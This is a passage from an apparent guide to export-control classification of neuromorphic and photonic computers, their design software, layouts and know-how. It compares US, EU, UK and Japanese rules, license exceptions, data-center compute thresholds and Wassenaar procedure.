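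ECCN 4E091 came from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026. The entry should therefore no longer apply, but an exporter of a very large model should check the current text.

### Compilers

Engineers use the word "compiler" for two kinds of program that the EAR treat very differently.

A network compiler translates a neural network into instructions for a finished chip. Each Loihi 2 core can hold about 7,800 neurons, so a network with 20,000 neurons needs at least three cores. The compiler assigns neurons to cores and fills in the tables that route their spikes. This is part of operating the chip, so the compiler has the same classification as the Lava extension.

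A hardware compiler translates a description of a circuit's logic into the physical layout of a new chip, which is development. A compiler designed specifically for neural computers belongs in 4D001.a. A general chip design program does not, even if Intel uses it to design Loihi, because its makers intended it for all kinds of chips. But 4D001.a also covers software "modified" for developing neural computers. If Intel adapted the general program to arrange learning circuits automatically, the adapted version could fall under 4D001.a, but the original would not.

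General chip design programs have their own entries. 3D006 covers certain programs specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, a recent type in which the gate surrounds the channel. Photonic designers are more likely to encounter 3D992.b, which covers software for combining several dies in one package if it can both plan their arrangement and design or simulate the dies and package together. A company that packages a photonic die with an electronic one may well use such software. Software under 3D992 requires a license for China and other embargoed countries, even if the finished processor is in the lower tier.

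Some compilers are used both to run networks and to design chips. Suppose a network compiler includes a simulator that estimates how fast a network would run on a 256-core chip that doesn't exist yet. The customer uses it to plan purchases, but the manufacturer uses it to design the next chip, and "development" includes design analyses. The exporter's best course is to make a separate version for each use. A version with detailed circuit models for the manufacturer's engineers is much more likely to fall under 4D001.a than a customer version for running networks.

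### Firmware

Firmware is software stored in a device to control its basic functions. Firmware exported inside a machine normally needs no separate classification, because the EAR definition of "equipment" includes firmware that works together with the parts. An update sent over the internet is a separate export of software.

The purpose of a photonic processor's firmware can depend on who runs it. The voltage that makes a modulator block light varies slightly between modulators and drifts with temperature. Firmware that regularly measures this voltage in the customer's server room is for operation and maintenance. A program that makes the same measurement on the factory test bench to reject bad chips is for production. If the machine is an optical computer, the factory program can fall under 4D001.a, but the customer's firmware does not. The hybrid machines from Lightmatter, Q.ANT and Lightelligence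 are probably not optical computers, in which case 4D001.a would not apply to either program.

A firmware update that unlocks a feature is harder to classify. For example, a manufacturer might disable a chip's learning circuits and later release an update that enables them. The hardware's classification doesn't change, because the chip was already capable of learning, and the update itself isn't clearly for development or production. When the drafters want to control this kind of unlocking, they can do so explicitly. In Category 3, 3D202 expressly covers software, and even activation codes, that release the full performance of certain frequency changers, but 4D001 has no such wording.

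### Photonic process design kits

A process design kit, or PDK, is the package a foundry gives chip designers so that the foundry can manufacture their designs. A photonic PDK typically contains rules, such as how tightly a waveguide may bend, and a library of ready-made parts such as splitters, modulators and detectors. The list defines a PDK as a software tool but covers it in a note on technology. Under that note, 3E001 doesn't apply to a PDK unless its libraries implement functions or technologies for items in 3A001.

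3E001 does not cover a kit with only basic parts. It could cover one with a complete signal processing block that combines a laser, a detector and waveguides, because 3A001.a.6 covers optical chips with those features. It could also cover a library with a fast enough analog-to-digital converter.

3E001 also exempts technology for chips in 3A001.a.3 to a.14 if the process is at 130 nanometers or coarser and the chip has no more than three metal layers. Technology for a photonic chip made at 180 nanometers with two metal layers is therefore exempt, even if the chip includes a laser. The exemption would not apply at 90 nanometers or with a fourth metal layer. The chip itself is controlled under 3A001.a.6 whether or not the know-how is exempt from 3E001.

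Entry 3D001 covers design software for chips in 3A001 only from paragraph b onward, so it leaves out software for designing the optical chips in a.6, the converters in a.5 and the Fourier transform chips in a.12.

None of these exceptions covers a kit for a true optical computer. The PDK note applies only to 3E001 and 3E905, an entry for gate-all-around manufacturing. If a foundry made a library of directly coupled optical logic elements specifically for such machines, the exporter would have to consider 4D001 and 4E001 as well.

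### A chip layout file

A layout file, usually in GDSII format, describes the shapes on every layer of a chip. It contains design data, not a program that a computer executes, so it belongs under technology. *Technology Definitions*, from DTSA, a Pentagon agency that reviews technology transfers, reproduces the EAR definition, whose examples include computer-aided design files.

A design file's classification number depends on what someone could make with it. A file for a successor to Loihi 2 that still has learning circuits belongs in 4E001, because those circuits make the chip a neural computer. A file with only the chip's standard input and output pads probably falls outside 4E001. NorthPole's layout is in 3E991 as long as the chip stays in the lower tier. The hypothetical 270-square-millimeter version would fall under 3A090.a, so its layout would move to 3E001.

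A note to 3E905 excludes layout files in GDSII format, but only from that entry, which covers manufacturing steps in a factory. The same file can still be controlled under 3E001 or 4E001, which exporters could easily overlook.

Another entry, 3E002, can apply to part of a layout even when the whole chip is uncontrolled. It covers know-how for processor cores that work with at least 32 bits and meet at least one of three performance tests. A core meets one of these tests if it completes more than eight 16-bit fixed-point multiply-accumulates per cycle. Many neuromorphic chips contain small processor cores, and adding a fast arithmetic unit to one could make it pass this test. Whole-number arithmetic doesn't count toward the test, and the entry excludes cores made at 130 nanometers or coarser with five or fewer metal layers.

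### More destinations than the hardware

For neural and optical computers, the software in 4D001 and the technology in 4E001 fall under NS Column 1, whereas the hardware in 4A004 falls under NS Column 2. Column 2 requires no license for most close US allies, including Germany and Japan, while Column 1 exempts only Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. A company can therefore ship a neural computer to Munich without a license, but it needs a license or an exception to send the software for designing one there.

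This follows reasoning familiar in export control, though it may seem too strict for an ally. A buyer who can design and manufacture a machine, rather than just own one, can make many more, including better ones.

A license exception called TSR, for "technology and software under restriction", removes much of the burden. According to BIS's *Technology and software under restriction (TSR)*, three conditions apply:

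1. The export needs a license for national security reasons only.
2. The destination is in Country Group B, a long list of countries, but is not Sudan or Ukraine. Germany, Japan, India and Taiwan are in the group, while China and Russia are not.
3. The recipient gives a written assurance before the export.

The recipient promises in the assurance not to pass the software or know-how to nationals of certain countries, including China and Russia, without authorization. The recipient also promises not to send those countries certain products made directly from the software or know-how. A German company that receives design software for a learning chip therefore has to know the nationality of the engineers who will use the software.

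License Exception TSR doesn't cover software or know-how for machines in 4A004.z, 4A090 or 3A090. Unofficial summaries can be wrong about this. For example, Base's *ECCN 4D090*, a page on a public data site, lists TSR as available for 4D090, but the regulation marks it "N/A".

TSR also excludes software for making machines above 29 weighted teraflops, and know-how for making machines above 70. Neuromorphic cores usually score zero on this measure, but a neural computer might include a conventional host rated at 40. The software for designing the whole machine would then be ineligible for TSR, but the know-how would still qualify.

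### A paper about a learning circuit

Suppose an engineer describes a circuit that strengthens a connection when a spike arrives just before a neuron fires. If the description is detailed enough to build the circuit, it is know-how for developing a neural computer. It belongs in 4E001 if it is in a confidential company memo, but it is outside the EAR if the engineer publishes it in a journal.

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists several such exclusions, which cover published information and software, the contents of patents and published patent applications, and what a university teaches in a catalog course. "Published" means available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A free download that requires the user to sign a confidentiality agreement doesn't qualify, so the Lava extension is treated differently from Lava itself. The engineer can also send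 the manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before it appears, if the intention is to publish it.

Another exclusion covers "technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily share its results and the researchers have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information without ending the exclusion.

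The exclusion doesn't cover controlled information that someone else gives the researchers for their work. Results also become subject to the EAR once the researchers decide to keep them proprietary (BIS, 2024).

### A university laboratory

If a company or university in the United States releases controlled know-how or source code to a foreign person there, the EAR also treat the release as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Know-how can be released through a document, a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals it. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not compiled object code.

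Imagine a neuromorphic laboratory at an American university. It has a Loihi 2 board, it is designing a learning chip of its own, and Intel has given it confidential circuit diagrams of Loihi's learning circuits. Four researchers want to study the diagrams, which probably belong in 4E001:

- A permanent resident of the United States who was born in China may see them, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR.
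- A Canadian may see them, because NS Column 1 doesn't apply to Canada.
- A German on a temporary visa needs a license, or TSR with a written assurance.
- A Chinese doctoral student on a temporary visa needs a license, because TSR doesn't extend to China.

Only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, so a researcher born in China who later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian. Older guidance in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) can mislead a university because it referred to the person's "home country or countries", which could mean that more than one counts.

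License Exception APP, the exception for computers, probably does not cover sharing know-how for a neural computer with the Chinese student, because BIS built it around the ordinary digital computers in 4A003. The March 2026 BIS text allows some deemed exports of design know-how to Chinese nationals for computers of up to 50 weighted teraflops. A chip that scores zero is below that limit, but a university should ask BIS before relying on the exception.

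Most of the student's work needs no license. The student can write programs in Lava and run them on the board, because using the board reveals none of the controlled circuit design. The student can also help design the laboratory's own learning circuit if the group intends to publish the results and doesn't draw on Intel's diagrams. If the group later decides to keep an improved version secret for a startup, the student's access to that version may require a license from then on.

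Sending the new chip's layout to a foundry in Taiwan requires more care. Even if the group is willing to publish its own circuits, it often can't publish the whole file, because the file contains library cells that the foundry supplied in confidence. If the group keeps the layout confidential, the file is probably classified under 4E001, and TSR could cover the export once the foundry gives its written assurance.

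The research exclusion applies only to information and software, so it doesn't cover the finished chip. A professor who takes a sample chip to a conference abroad is exporting hardware, and the university has to classify it as a company would.

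## What the classification means for a shipment

Suppose an American company sells a neuromorphic board for $4,000 and can fit it with any of three chips. The chips differ in whether they can learn and in their total processing performance (TPP), the score used in the AI accelerator thresholds.

- The **learning board** has a slow chip that can change its own connections. Its TPP is 100, and the board falls under 4A004.b as a neural computer.
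- The **inference board** only runs networks that someone has already trained. Its chip has a TPP of 1,500, just below the lowest threshold, so the board falls under 4A994.
- The **data center board** also only runs trained networks, but its chip has a TPP of 5,000, about three times NorthPole's. It falls under 4A090.a.

### Germany, India and China

The company can send all three boards to an ordinary German buyer without a license. Germany has no X under NS Column 2 or AT Column 1, so the learning board and the inference board do not need a license. The data center board formally required one until the interim rule of 19 November 2026 ended the worldwide license requirement.

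The three answers are the same for India, although the learning board would have needed a license there before August 2018. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017. A BIS rule (Federal Register, 2018) then removed India's X under NS Column 2 and moved the country into Group A:5, which gets the widest use of one of the main license exceptions. BIS also had to replace India with Chad as the destination in its teaching example about the invented item 2A000.

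The learning board needs a license for export to China because China has an X under NS Column 2. The inference board has only anti-terrorism controls, which don't apply to China, so it can be shipped to a civilian buyer there without a license. The data center board needs a license for regional stability reasons.

The table adds Taiwan and Brazil. It assumes a civilian buyer with no parent company in China or another embargoed country.

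| Destination | Learning board (4A004.b) | Inference board (4A994) | Data center board (4A090.a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No license | No license | No license |
| India | No license | No license | No license |
| China | License | No license | License |
| Taiwan | License or exception | No license | No license |
| Brazil | License or exception | No license | License, unless the buyer qualifies as US-headquartered |

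### When the slow board is harder to ship

A Chinese toy company can therefore buy the inference board freely but not the learning board, even though the learning board's chip has a fifteenth of the TPP. Shipping the learning board to Taiwan requires a license or an exception, while shipping the data center board, which has 50 times the TPP, requires neither.

The two controls apply to different lists of countries. NS Column 2 covers most of the world outside a group of allies and partners. The regional stability control on AI hardware covers particular groups of countries that worry the US government, and Taiwan is not in any of them.

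Until November 2026, the data center board was also easier to ship to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement. The November rule ended that exception for most buyers, but it still exempts qualifying buyers with an American parent if the exporter reports the shipment. An American company's laboratory in Brazil can therefore receive the data center board without a license, but it needs a license or an exception for the learning board.

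A board that learned and had a TPP of 5,000 would fall under 4A004.z, where the national security and regional stability requirements both apply. BIS notes that an exporter must apply for a license unless an exception overcomes each requirement.

### What the exceptions are worth

The $5,000 exception for low-value shipments (LVS) doesn't help with any of the three original destinations. Shipping the learning board to Germany or India doesn't require a license, and LVS covers only Country Group B, which doesn't include China.

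LVS is more useful for shipments to Taiwan or Brazil. A $4,000 learning board qualifies, but an order for two exceeds the $5,000 limit for items in 4A004, and the exporter may not split the order to get around it. LVS also caps a year's shipments to one customer at 12 times the limit, which is $60,000, or 15 boards.

For a larger order to Taiwan, the exporter can use License Exception STA, which covers some shipments to trusted destinations. Entry 4A004 does not contain the special paragraph that would exclude its items from the part of STA that applies to Taiwan. The buyer has to sign a statement accepting conditions on what happens to the boards afterward. STA also covers Singapore but not Brazil, so an exporter sending two learning boards to Brazil would normally have to apply for a license.

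Some exceptions depend on the circumstances of the export and aren't listed in the entry. One of these, TMP, is for temporary exports and may cover a learning board that is sent to a trade fair in Shanghai and then returned.

The data center board can't use LVS, whatever its price. In the August 2026 eCFR text, 4A090 had its own set of exceptions. The most relevant for China is NAC, which requires the exporter to notify BIS in advance. NAC can cover a powerful chip not designed or marketed for data centers, or a data center chip in the lower tier, 3A090.b. The data center board fits neither description.

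Another exception, ACM, helps companies that make or develop advanced chips in certain countries. The August text made it available for 4A090 and for fast digital computers in 4A003.z, but not for fast neural or optical computers in 4A004.z. The entries give no reason for the difference, which may be an oversight. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule kept ACM but removed several exceptions from the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. One exception from that rule let exporters send a buyer a limited amount of computing power each year. According to a summary on JD Supra, the items eligible for it included 4A004.z.1.

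### How BIS decides an application for China

An exporter that needs a license may still get one. For the learning board, BIS applies its national security policy for China, under which officials consider the risk that the board will end up with a military user. They generally approve exports to civilian buyers for civilian uses and presume denial if the item would contribute materially to Chinese weapons systems. A university group that studies electronic noses is therefore more likely to get the board than a company that makes guidance systems.

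For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed export license applications for AI hardware with a presumption of denial. In January 2026, it switched to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

The data center board's chip is well within the first limit. The second limit may hardly matter for neuromorphic hardware, because a chip that keeps all its weights next to its computing circuits may not use any DRAM, the memory that usually sits in separate chips beside a processor.

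The conditions are a much bigger obstacle. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes them in detail:

- The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, so a model introduced later doesn't qualify.
- Chinese orders must not delay American ones or take foundry capacity from them.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
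- The recipient must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before every shipment.

The limit on volume would hurt a small company most. If it had sold 40 data center boards in the United States, it could send at most 20 to China and Macau combined. It would also have to pay a laboratory to test each consignment, however small. BIS (2026) also requires a list of remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

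The policy covers only direct exports from the United States. If the company first sent its boards to a German warehouse and then sold them to China, BIS would review the license application under a presumption of denial. The same presumption would apply if a Chinese company ordered the boards through a subsidiary in Singapore.

None of these conditions applies to the learning board, so its exporter has less paperwork to prepare. But BIS has not published a performance level for the board below which it promises a particular kind of review.

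### The rule of November 2026

The November rule changed where advanced AI hardware needs a license and who may use it remotely. BIS issued the rule but says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, so an exporter who searches it for "artificial intelligence" will miss most of the relevant passages.

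For hardware in 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, the rule restored license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security concerns, missile concerns and arms embargoes. It added Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials. BIS also warned that it may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements if governments tolerate evasion.

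Under an older requirement, an exporter needs a license to ship anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it to another section of the regulations, and some exporters thought it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025. BIS has since said that the requirement did not lapse, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

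Even for a shipment to Germany, the data center board needs a license if the Munich buyer belongs to a Chinese corporate group. The learning board doesn't, because the license requirement based on a buyer's headquarters covers only the advanced AI entries.

### Renting computing power

A Chinese company could avoid these requirements by renting time on someone else's chips in a third country. The November rule therefore requires a license to supply advanced hardware to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

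An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data center with 757 H100s provides 11,984,824 TPP, which is below the limit. Adding one more brings the total to 12,000,656, which is above it. Operators often buy servers with eight GPUs each, and a data center can have 94 of these before the next one puts it over the limit.

Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in each of two linked buildings would be over the threshold. The control also applies if the chips' use changes later, so an operator that imports chips for European customers may need a license if it then rents them to Chinese customers.

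Operators that provided this much computing power before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

Ordinary 4A004 hardware apparently doesn't count toward the 12,000,000 TPP threshold because, like NorthPole, it is outside 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs. On Intel's headline figure, each Hala Point has a combined TPP of 160,000, so 75 of them would total 12,000,000 if they counted. If they don't, an operator could rent out 100 without reaching the threshold, although exporting the machines might still require a license under 4A004.

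How the rule applies to a mixed machine is less certain. Adding one H100 to Hala Point could move the whole machine into 4A004.z. The operator might then count only the H100's TPP of 15,832, or the whole machine's TPP of roughly 176,000. Counting only the H100 seems more sensible, because the rule is meant for advanced AI hardware and the neuromorphic chips would not count on their own. But the listed item is the complete machine, so an official could defend the larger figure. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster list the method of adding up TPP among the points worth raising.

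Under the January rule's conditions, a Chinese AI company can ask an American exporter to apply for a license to ship it H200-class chips for use in China. It can also rent up to 12,000,000 TPP from a data center abroad without triggering the new November control, or more if the supplier gets a license. If its own foreign subsidiary tries to buy the chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial to the license application. The summary of the November rule mentions no change to the January policy.

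### Buyers and uses that change the answer

The inference board needs no license for an ordinary customer in China, but it does need one if the exporter knows that the customer is military. 4A994 is on the BIS list of items that need a license for Chinese military users and uses. The definition of a military user includes a private company that supports military production. An exporter can't ignore obvious signs that a customer is military, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable.

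BIS introduced a separate control on supercomputers in October 2022. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point calculations per second. Either the learning board or the inference board needs a license if the exporter knows it will go into such a system in China. Hala Point is probably not a supercomputer under this definition, since its neuromorphic cores don't do floating-point arithmetic.

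The exporter also has to check the buyer against the Entity List, which names companies, institutes and people that BIS considers a risk. For many of them, everything subject to the EAR requires a license, including EAR99 items such as the programming extension for Loihi. License exceptions usually don't apply.

Subsidiaries complicate this check. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Listed parties' shares are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another. BIS suspended the rule during trade talks with China and set 10 November 2026 as the new effective date. An exporter should check whether BIS has postponed it again, and should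 examine the ownership of any Chinese buyer in the meantime.

Shipments to Russia and Belarus need a license under any ECCN on the list. That includes the inference board, even though its entry carries only anti-terrorism controls.

### Boards that become part of foreign machines

US export rules can still apply to a board after it leaves the United States. Suppose a German company buys learning boards, builds them into neural computers and sells the computers to China. The EAR cover a computer if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. For most embargoed and terrorism-listed destinations, the limit is 10 percent.

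With one $4,000 board, the controlled share is 20 percent and the machine is outside the EAR. A second board raises the share to 40 percent, and the German company then needs an American license as well as any that German law requires. Five inference boards in a machine for China add nothing to the share, because only parts that would need a license for the destination count.

The data center control has no such allowance. Morrison Foerster says that a reexporter who knows of the prohibited use can't rely on the percentage limits, even if the American item is a small part of a foreign-made system.

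A foreign item with no American parts can also fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology. For example, a German company might design a learning chip from confidential American circuit diagrams that it received under a written assurance. The chip would be subject to the EAR if the company shipped it to China, because it is a direct product of that technology and is controlled for national security reasons.

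The corresponding rule for the most powerful chips is much broader. It can apply because the factory used American equipment, as nearly every advanced factory does, and the November rule left its worldwide scope unchanged. A slow chip that can learn would normally be outside both rules if a German company designed it with its own know-how and ordered it from a Taiwanese foundry.

Miller & Chevalier report that mistakes about foreign-made items have become a focus of BIS enforcement. These questions are hard, and a company can get them wrong even after classifying its own product correctly.

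### Asking BIS for a classification

An exporter who can't tell whether a chip is a neural computer can ask BIS for a formal classification. To get one, the exporter must submit a complete application, with all the relevant facts and documents, through BIS's online system, SNAP-R. An informal answer by telephone doesn't count as a formal classification. The regulations give BIS 14 days to answer a complete request, but difficult ones can take longer.

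The application should propose an ECCN and explain how the product compares with the wording of the entry. For a neuromorphic chip, useful evidence includes:

- a diagram of where the weights are and which circuits can change them
- a description of each learning rule, with an example of a weight before and after an update
- an explanation of whether the chip can add or remove connections, or only change their weights
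- the peak rate of dense multiply-accumulates, the bit lengths and the area of the logic dies
- brochures and manuals, especially any that advertise learning or data center use

For an optical processor, the essential document is the signal path diagram. BIS also needs to know whether the laser is inside the chip, how fast the converters run and whether the product is a chip, a card or a complete computer.

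The exporter should also point out the weak spots in its case. If a learning chip can only adjust existing connections, the exporter should say so in the application and ask BIS how it interprets "weights and numbers". If the application leaves out the learning circuits, the company might get the answer it wants, but that answer wouldn't apply to the actual chip.

A classification gives the item's ECCN. The exporter still has to determine whether the particular buyer is acceptable and do the other checks. For a question about interpretation or a planned transaction, the exporter can request an advisory opinion.

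BIS normally keeps the information in these applications confidential. This protects companies' designs, but it also prevents a startup from looking up how BIS classified a competitor's chip. Two companies may therefore ship similar products under different classification numbers without knowing it.

Ordinary business often reveals classification errors. A new compliance officer rereads an old datasheet, a customer asks for the ECCN and disagrees with it, or a company that wants to buy the exporter reviews its shipping records. Officials can also compare the maker's advertising with export filings, which give the ECCN, value and destination of many shipments. Under the January policy for China, the laboratory test before each shipment could expose a wrong performance figure.

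An exporter who finds a mistake can disclose it voluntarily, which usually reduces the penalty. The company should first stop similar shipments and work out which past ones needed a license. If it wrongly shipped the learning board as 4A994, its sales to Germany and India needed no license under either number. Its sales to China did need one, as did any sales to Taiwan or Brazil that no license exception covered.

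BIS may soon be better able to find such mistakes on its own. BIS's enforcement budget rose by $44 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier, and the agency has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, partly to hire specialized engineers.

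## How other jurisdictions classify the same hardware

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan all took their entries for neural and optical computers from the same Wassenaar Arrangement text, so their rules for this hardware are mostly similar. A company that designs its own neuromorphic boards in Dresden, without American parts or technology, may have to follow only German and European rules.

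Intel's Loihi 2, which learns in hardware, and Q.ANT's photonic card, a hybrid of optics and electronics, make good test cases.

### One definition in four lists

| List | Neural and optical computers | Software to design or make them |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 4.A.4.b, "neural computers"; 4.A.4.c, "optical computers" | 4.D.1.a |
| European Union | 4A004.b and 4A004.c, same terms | 4D001.a |
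| United Kingdom | 4A004.b and 4A004.c, same terms | 4D001.a |
| Japan | Item 8 of the goods table, "ニューラルコンピュータ" and "光コンピュータ" | Item 8 of a separate technology table |

The EU list is Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. Britain kept an older EU regulation after Brexit and now updates its list separately, while Northern Ireland still follows the EU. In Japan, a cabinet order names computers in general, an ordinance of the trade ministry (METI) names the types, and METI's notices explain the terms. Japanese law treats programs as a form of technology, so software has no product group of its own.

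The definitions match the American ones in substance, including the awkward phrases "weights and numbers" and "directly coupled optical devices", and the software rule matches too. Loihi 2 is therefore very likely a neural computer in all four systems, Q.ANT's card is probably not an optical computer in any of them, and the software entry doesn't cover a kit for programming either one.

Each government interprets the control list for itself. Germany's licensing office, BAFA, tells exporters in writing whether a product is listed, and it is not required to agree with BIS. Every official language version of the EU regulation has equal legal force, so if "weights and numbers" is ambiguous in English, a court can compare the German and French wording.

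An exporter of a bare chip also has to check 3A001.a.9, the old paragraph on neural network chips, in the exporting country's control list in force on the day of shipment. That paragraph is empty in the US list. If Wassenaar deleted it, the other lists should have dropped it too when they were updated. If the United States acted alone, a chip that only runs a trained network could still need a license to be exported from Germany or Japan.

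### Parts, finished products and people

European law has no general definition of "specially designed", so a German exporter can't rely on the releases in the American test. If a chip is also sold for doorbell cameras, the exporter has to argue from the ordinary meaning of the words that it wasn't specially designed for a neural computer.

The EU list has a written rule for finished products that the American version of 4A004 lacks. A product that is not on the list needs a license if a controlled component is its "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose. To decide whether a component is the principal element, exporters weigh its quantity, value and know-how. A €4,000 learning board in a €200 metal case almost certainly qualifies, while a €5 learning chip soldered into a €120 camera is unlikely to.

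The rules for a university laboratory differ more, because the EU has no general equivalent of the American rule on deemed exports. A professor in Munich can normally show a Chinese student in the laboratory confidential diagrams of a learning circuit, but needs a license to email them to the student in Shanghai. A narrower European rule on technical assistance applies if the professor knows the help is for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

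Japan's approach is closer to the American one. Japan has long controlled transfers of listed technology to non-residents inside the country, and since May 2022 its controls have also covered some residents under the strong influence of a foreign government or employer. A Chinese student who has lived in Tokyo for two years on a Chinese government scholarship may therefore need a license to see the diagrams, while one who is self-funded may not.

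### Where the German board needs a license

Unlike the American rules, the EU regulation requires an authorization to export any Annex I item from the EU, whatever the destination. Most of these items, including neural computers, can move between member states without an authorization.

A standing permission called EU001 lets exporters ship to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (including Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States without applying for each shipment. Exporters still have to register and report their use of it.

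| Destination | Learning board from the United States | Same board from Germany |
|---|---|---|
| France | No license | No license |
| Japan | No license | EU001 |
| India | No license | License |
| Taiwan | License or exception | License |
| China | License | License |

The German entries for India, Taiwan and China are based on the assumption that no national general authorization applies. Germany has several such authorizations, and some may cover small shipments.

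Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement share a control list but can treat the same customer differently. The United States dropped its license requirement for India after India joined the Arrangement, but the EU never added India to EU001. A buyer in Bangalore may therefore get a learning board from California sooner than an identical one from Dresden.

### Nothing like TPP in the common list

The Wassenaar list doesn't use total processing performance (TPP) and still measures computers in weighted teraflops. The .z paragraphs are also an American addition.

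The EU's 2025 update, Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, brought its control list closer to the US entries and has been in force since 15 November 2025. Most of its new controls concern quantum computers, the cooling systems and electronics they need, and machines for making and inspecting chips. The Commission's description also includes advanced computing integrated circuits and electronic assemblies, the part of the list most relevant to makers of fast AI chips. It gives field programmable logic devices, which include FPGAs, as an example.

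Exactly where the EU put those limits matters little to makers of neuromorphic and photonic computers. Even at 16 bits, Q.ANT's card has a TPP of 0.128, or 1/12,500 of the lowest American threshold, and Loihi 2 is also far below that threshold. A European limit low enough to include either of them would also include many ordinary processors.

In April 2024, Britain added export controls on quantum and cryogenic technology, chip-making and advanced materials work. Japan added 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to its controls in 2023, and quantum computers and related items in 2024. Its 2025 revision extended the controls on advanced chips, so a Japanese exporter of a fast accelerator should check the current ordinance. None of these measures was aimed at spiking or optical computing.

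The older entries for optical chips with internal lasers and for fast converters come from Wassenaar and therefore apply in Europe as well.

### A European maker with no American technology

Suppose the Dresden company offers two boards. One learns and has a TPP of 100, while the other only runs trained networks and has a TPP of 5,000.

The slow board is in 4A004.b, so the company needs a German license to sell it to China, but normally no American one.

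The fast board is outside 4A004. Unless the 2025 update covers it, European law lets the company ship it to an ordinary civilian buyer in China without a license. American law may still require one, because it has a broad rule on powerful chips made in factories that use American equipment.

A photonic processor has the best chance of avoiding export controls. If its logic isn't directly coupled, its laser is separate and its converters are slow enough, it can fall outside the European list and far below the American thresholds.

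An unlisted product can still need a license because of its use. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, authorities can stop a shipment that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it. Britain has applied its own military end-use control to China since May 2022. EU member states can also make national lists under Article 9, and Article 10 lets one member state require a license for an item on another's list.

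### Forty-two votes

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia but not China. A government that wants to change the control list sends a proposal to the others, and technical experts discuss the wording over several meetings. The members then decide at a plenary in Vienna, normally in December, and every member has to agree. Putting a change into national law can then take a year or more.

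Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement much harder. The members still adopted some changes that December, including the higher limit for computer software and know-how. But Western governments say Russia has since blocked most proposals for new controls, particularly on quantum computers and chip-making. Russia is a target of these governments' export controls, so it has little reason to help improve them.

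The same rule also keeps old entries in place. If all members but one agreed that "neural computers" should mean only chips that learn, or that the entry was no longer needed, the one objection would leave the entry unchanged. A government can still interpret the entry narrowly, or license such exports generously, without the other members' approval.

Governments have written matching entries into their national laws to add controls without Russia's agreement. The Netherlands and Japan restricted chip-making equipment in 2023, and Spain adopted a national list that year. France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan added quantum or semiconductor items in 2024.

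The United States joined in September 2024 with new entries, including 4A906 for quantum computers. It also created a license exception, IEC (Implemented Export Controls). The American license requirement applies nearly everywhere, but IEC lifts it for destinations that have adopted equivalent controls. An American company can therefore send a 40-qubit machine to such a country without a license, and the government there is expected to decide whether the machine may be re-exported. The exception also encourages governments to keep their control lists up to date, because a country that falls behind loses easy access to American goods.

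The separate national lists were awkward for EU exporters because a machine could need a license for export from France but not from Austria. The 2025 update added many of the items to Annex I. Under the regulation, that list should follow commitments member states have made in the international regimes. The Commission relied on their commitments to Wassenaar partners, even though Russia's objection had kept the entries off the formal Wassenaar list.

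These governments have concentrated on adding controls and did not rewrite 4A004 in any of the measures. A slow chip that learns therefore remains on the common list, while the controls on fast accelerators are still largely national.

### China's dual-use list

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and never agreed to adopt 4A004. It has two export control systems that can apply to this hardware, one for dual-use items and one for technology.

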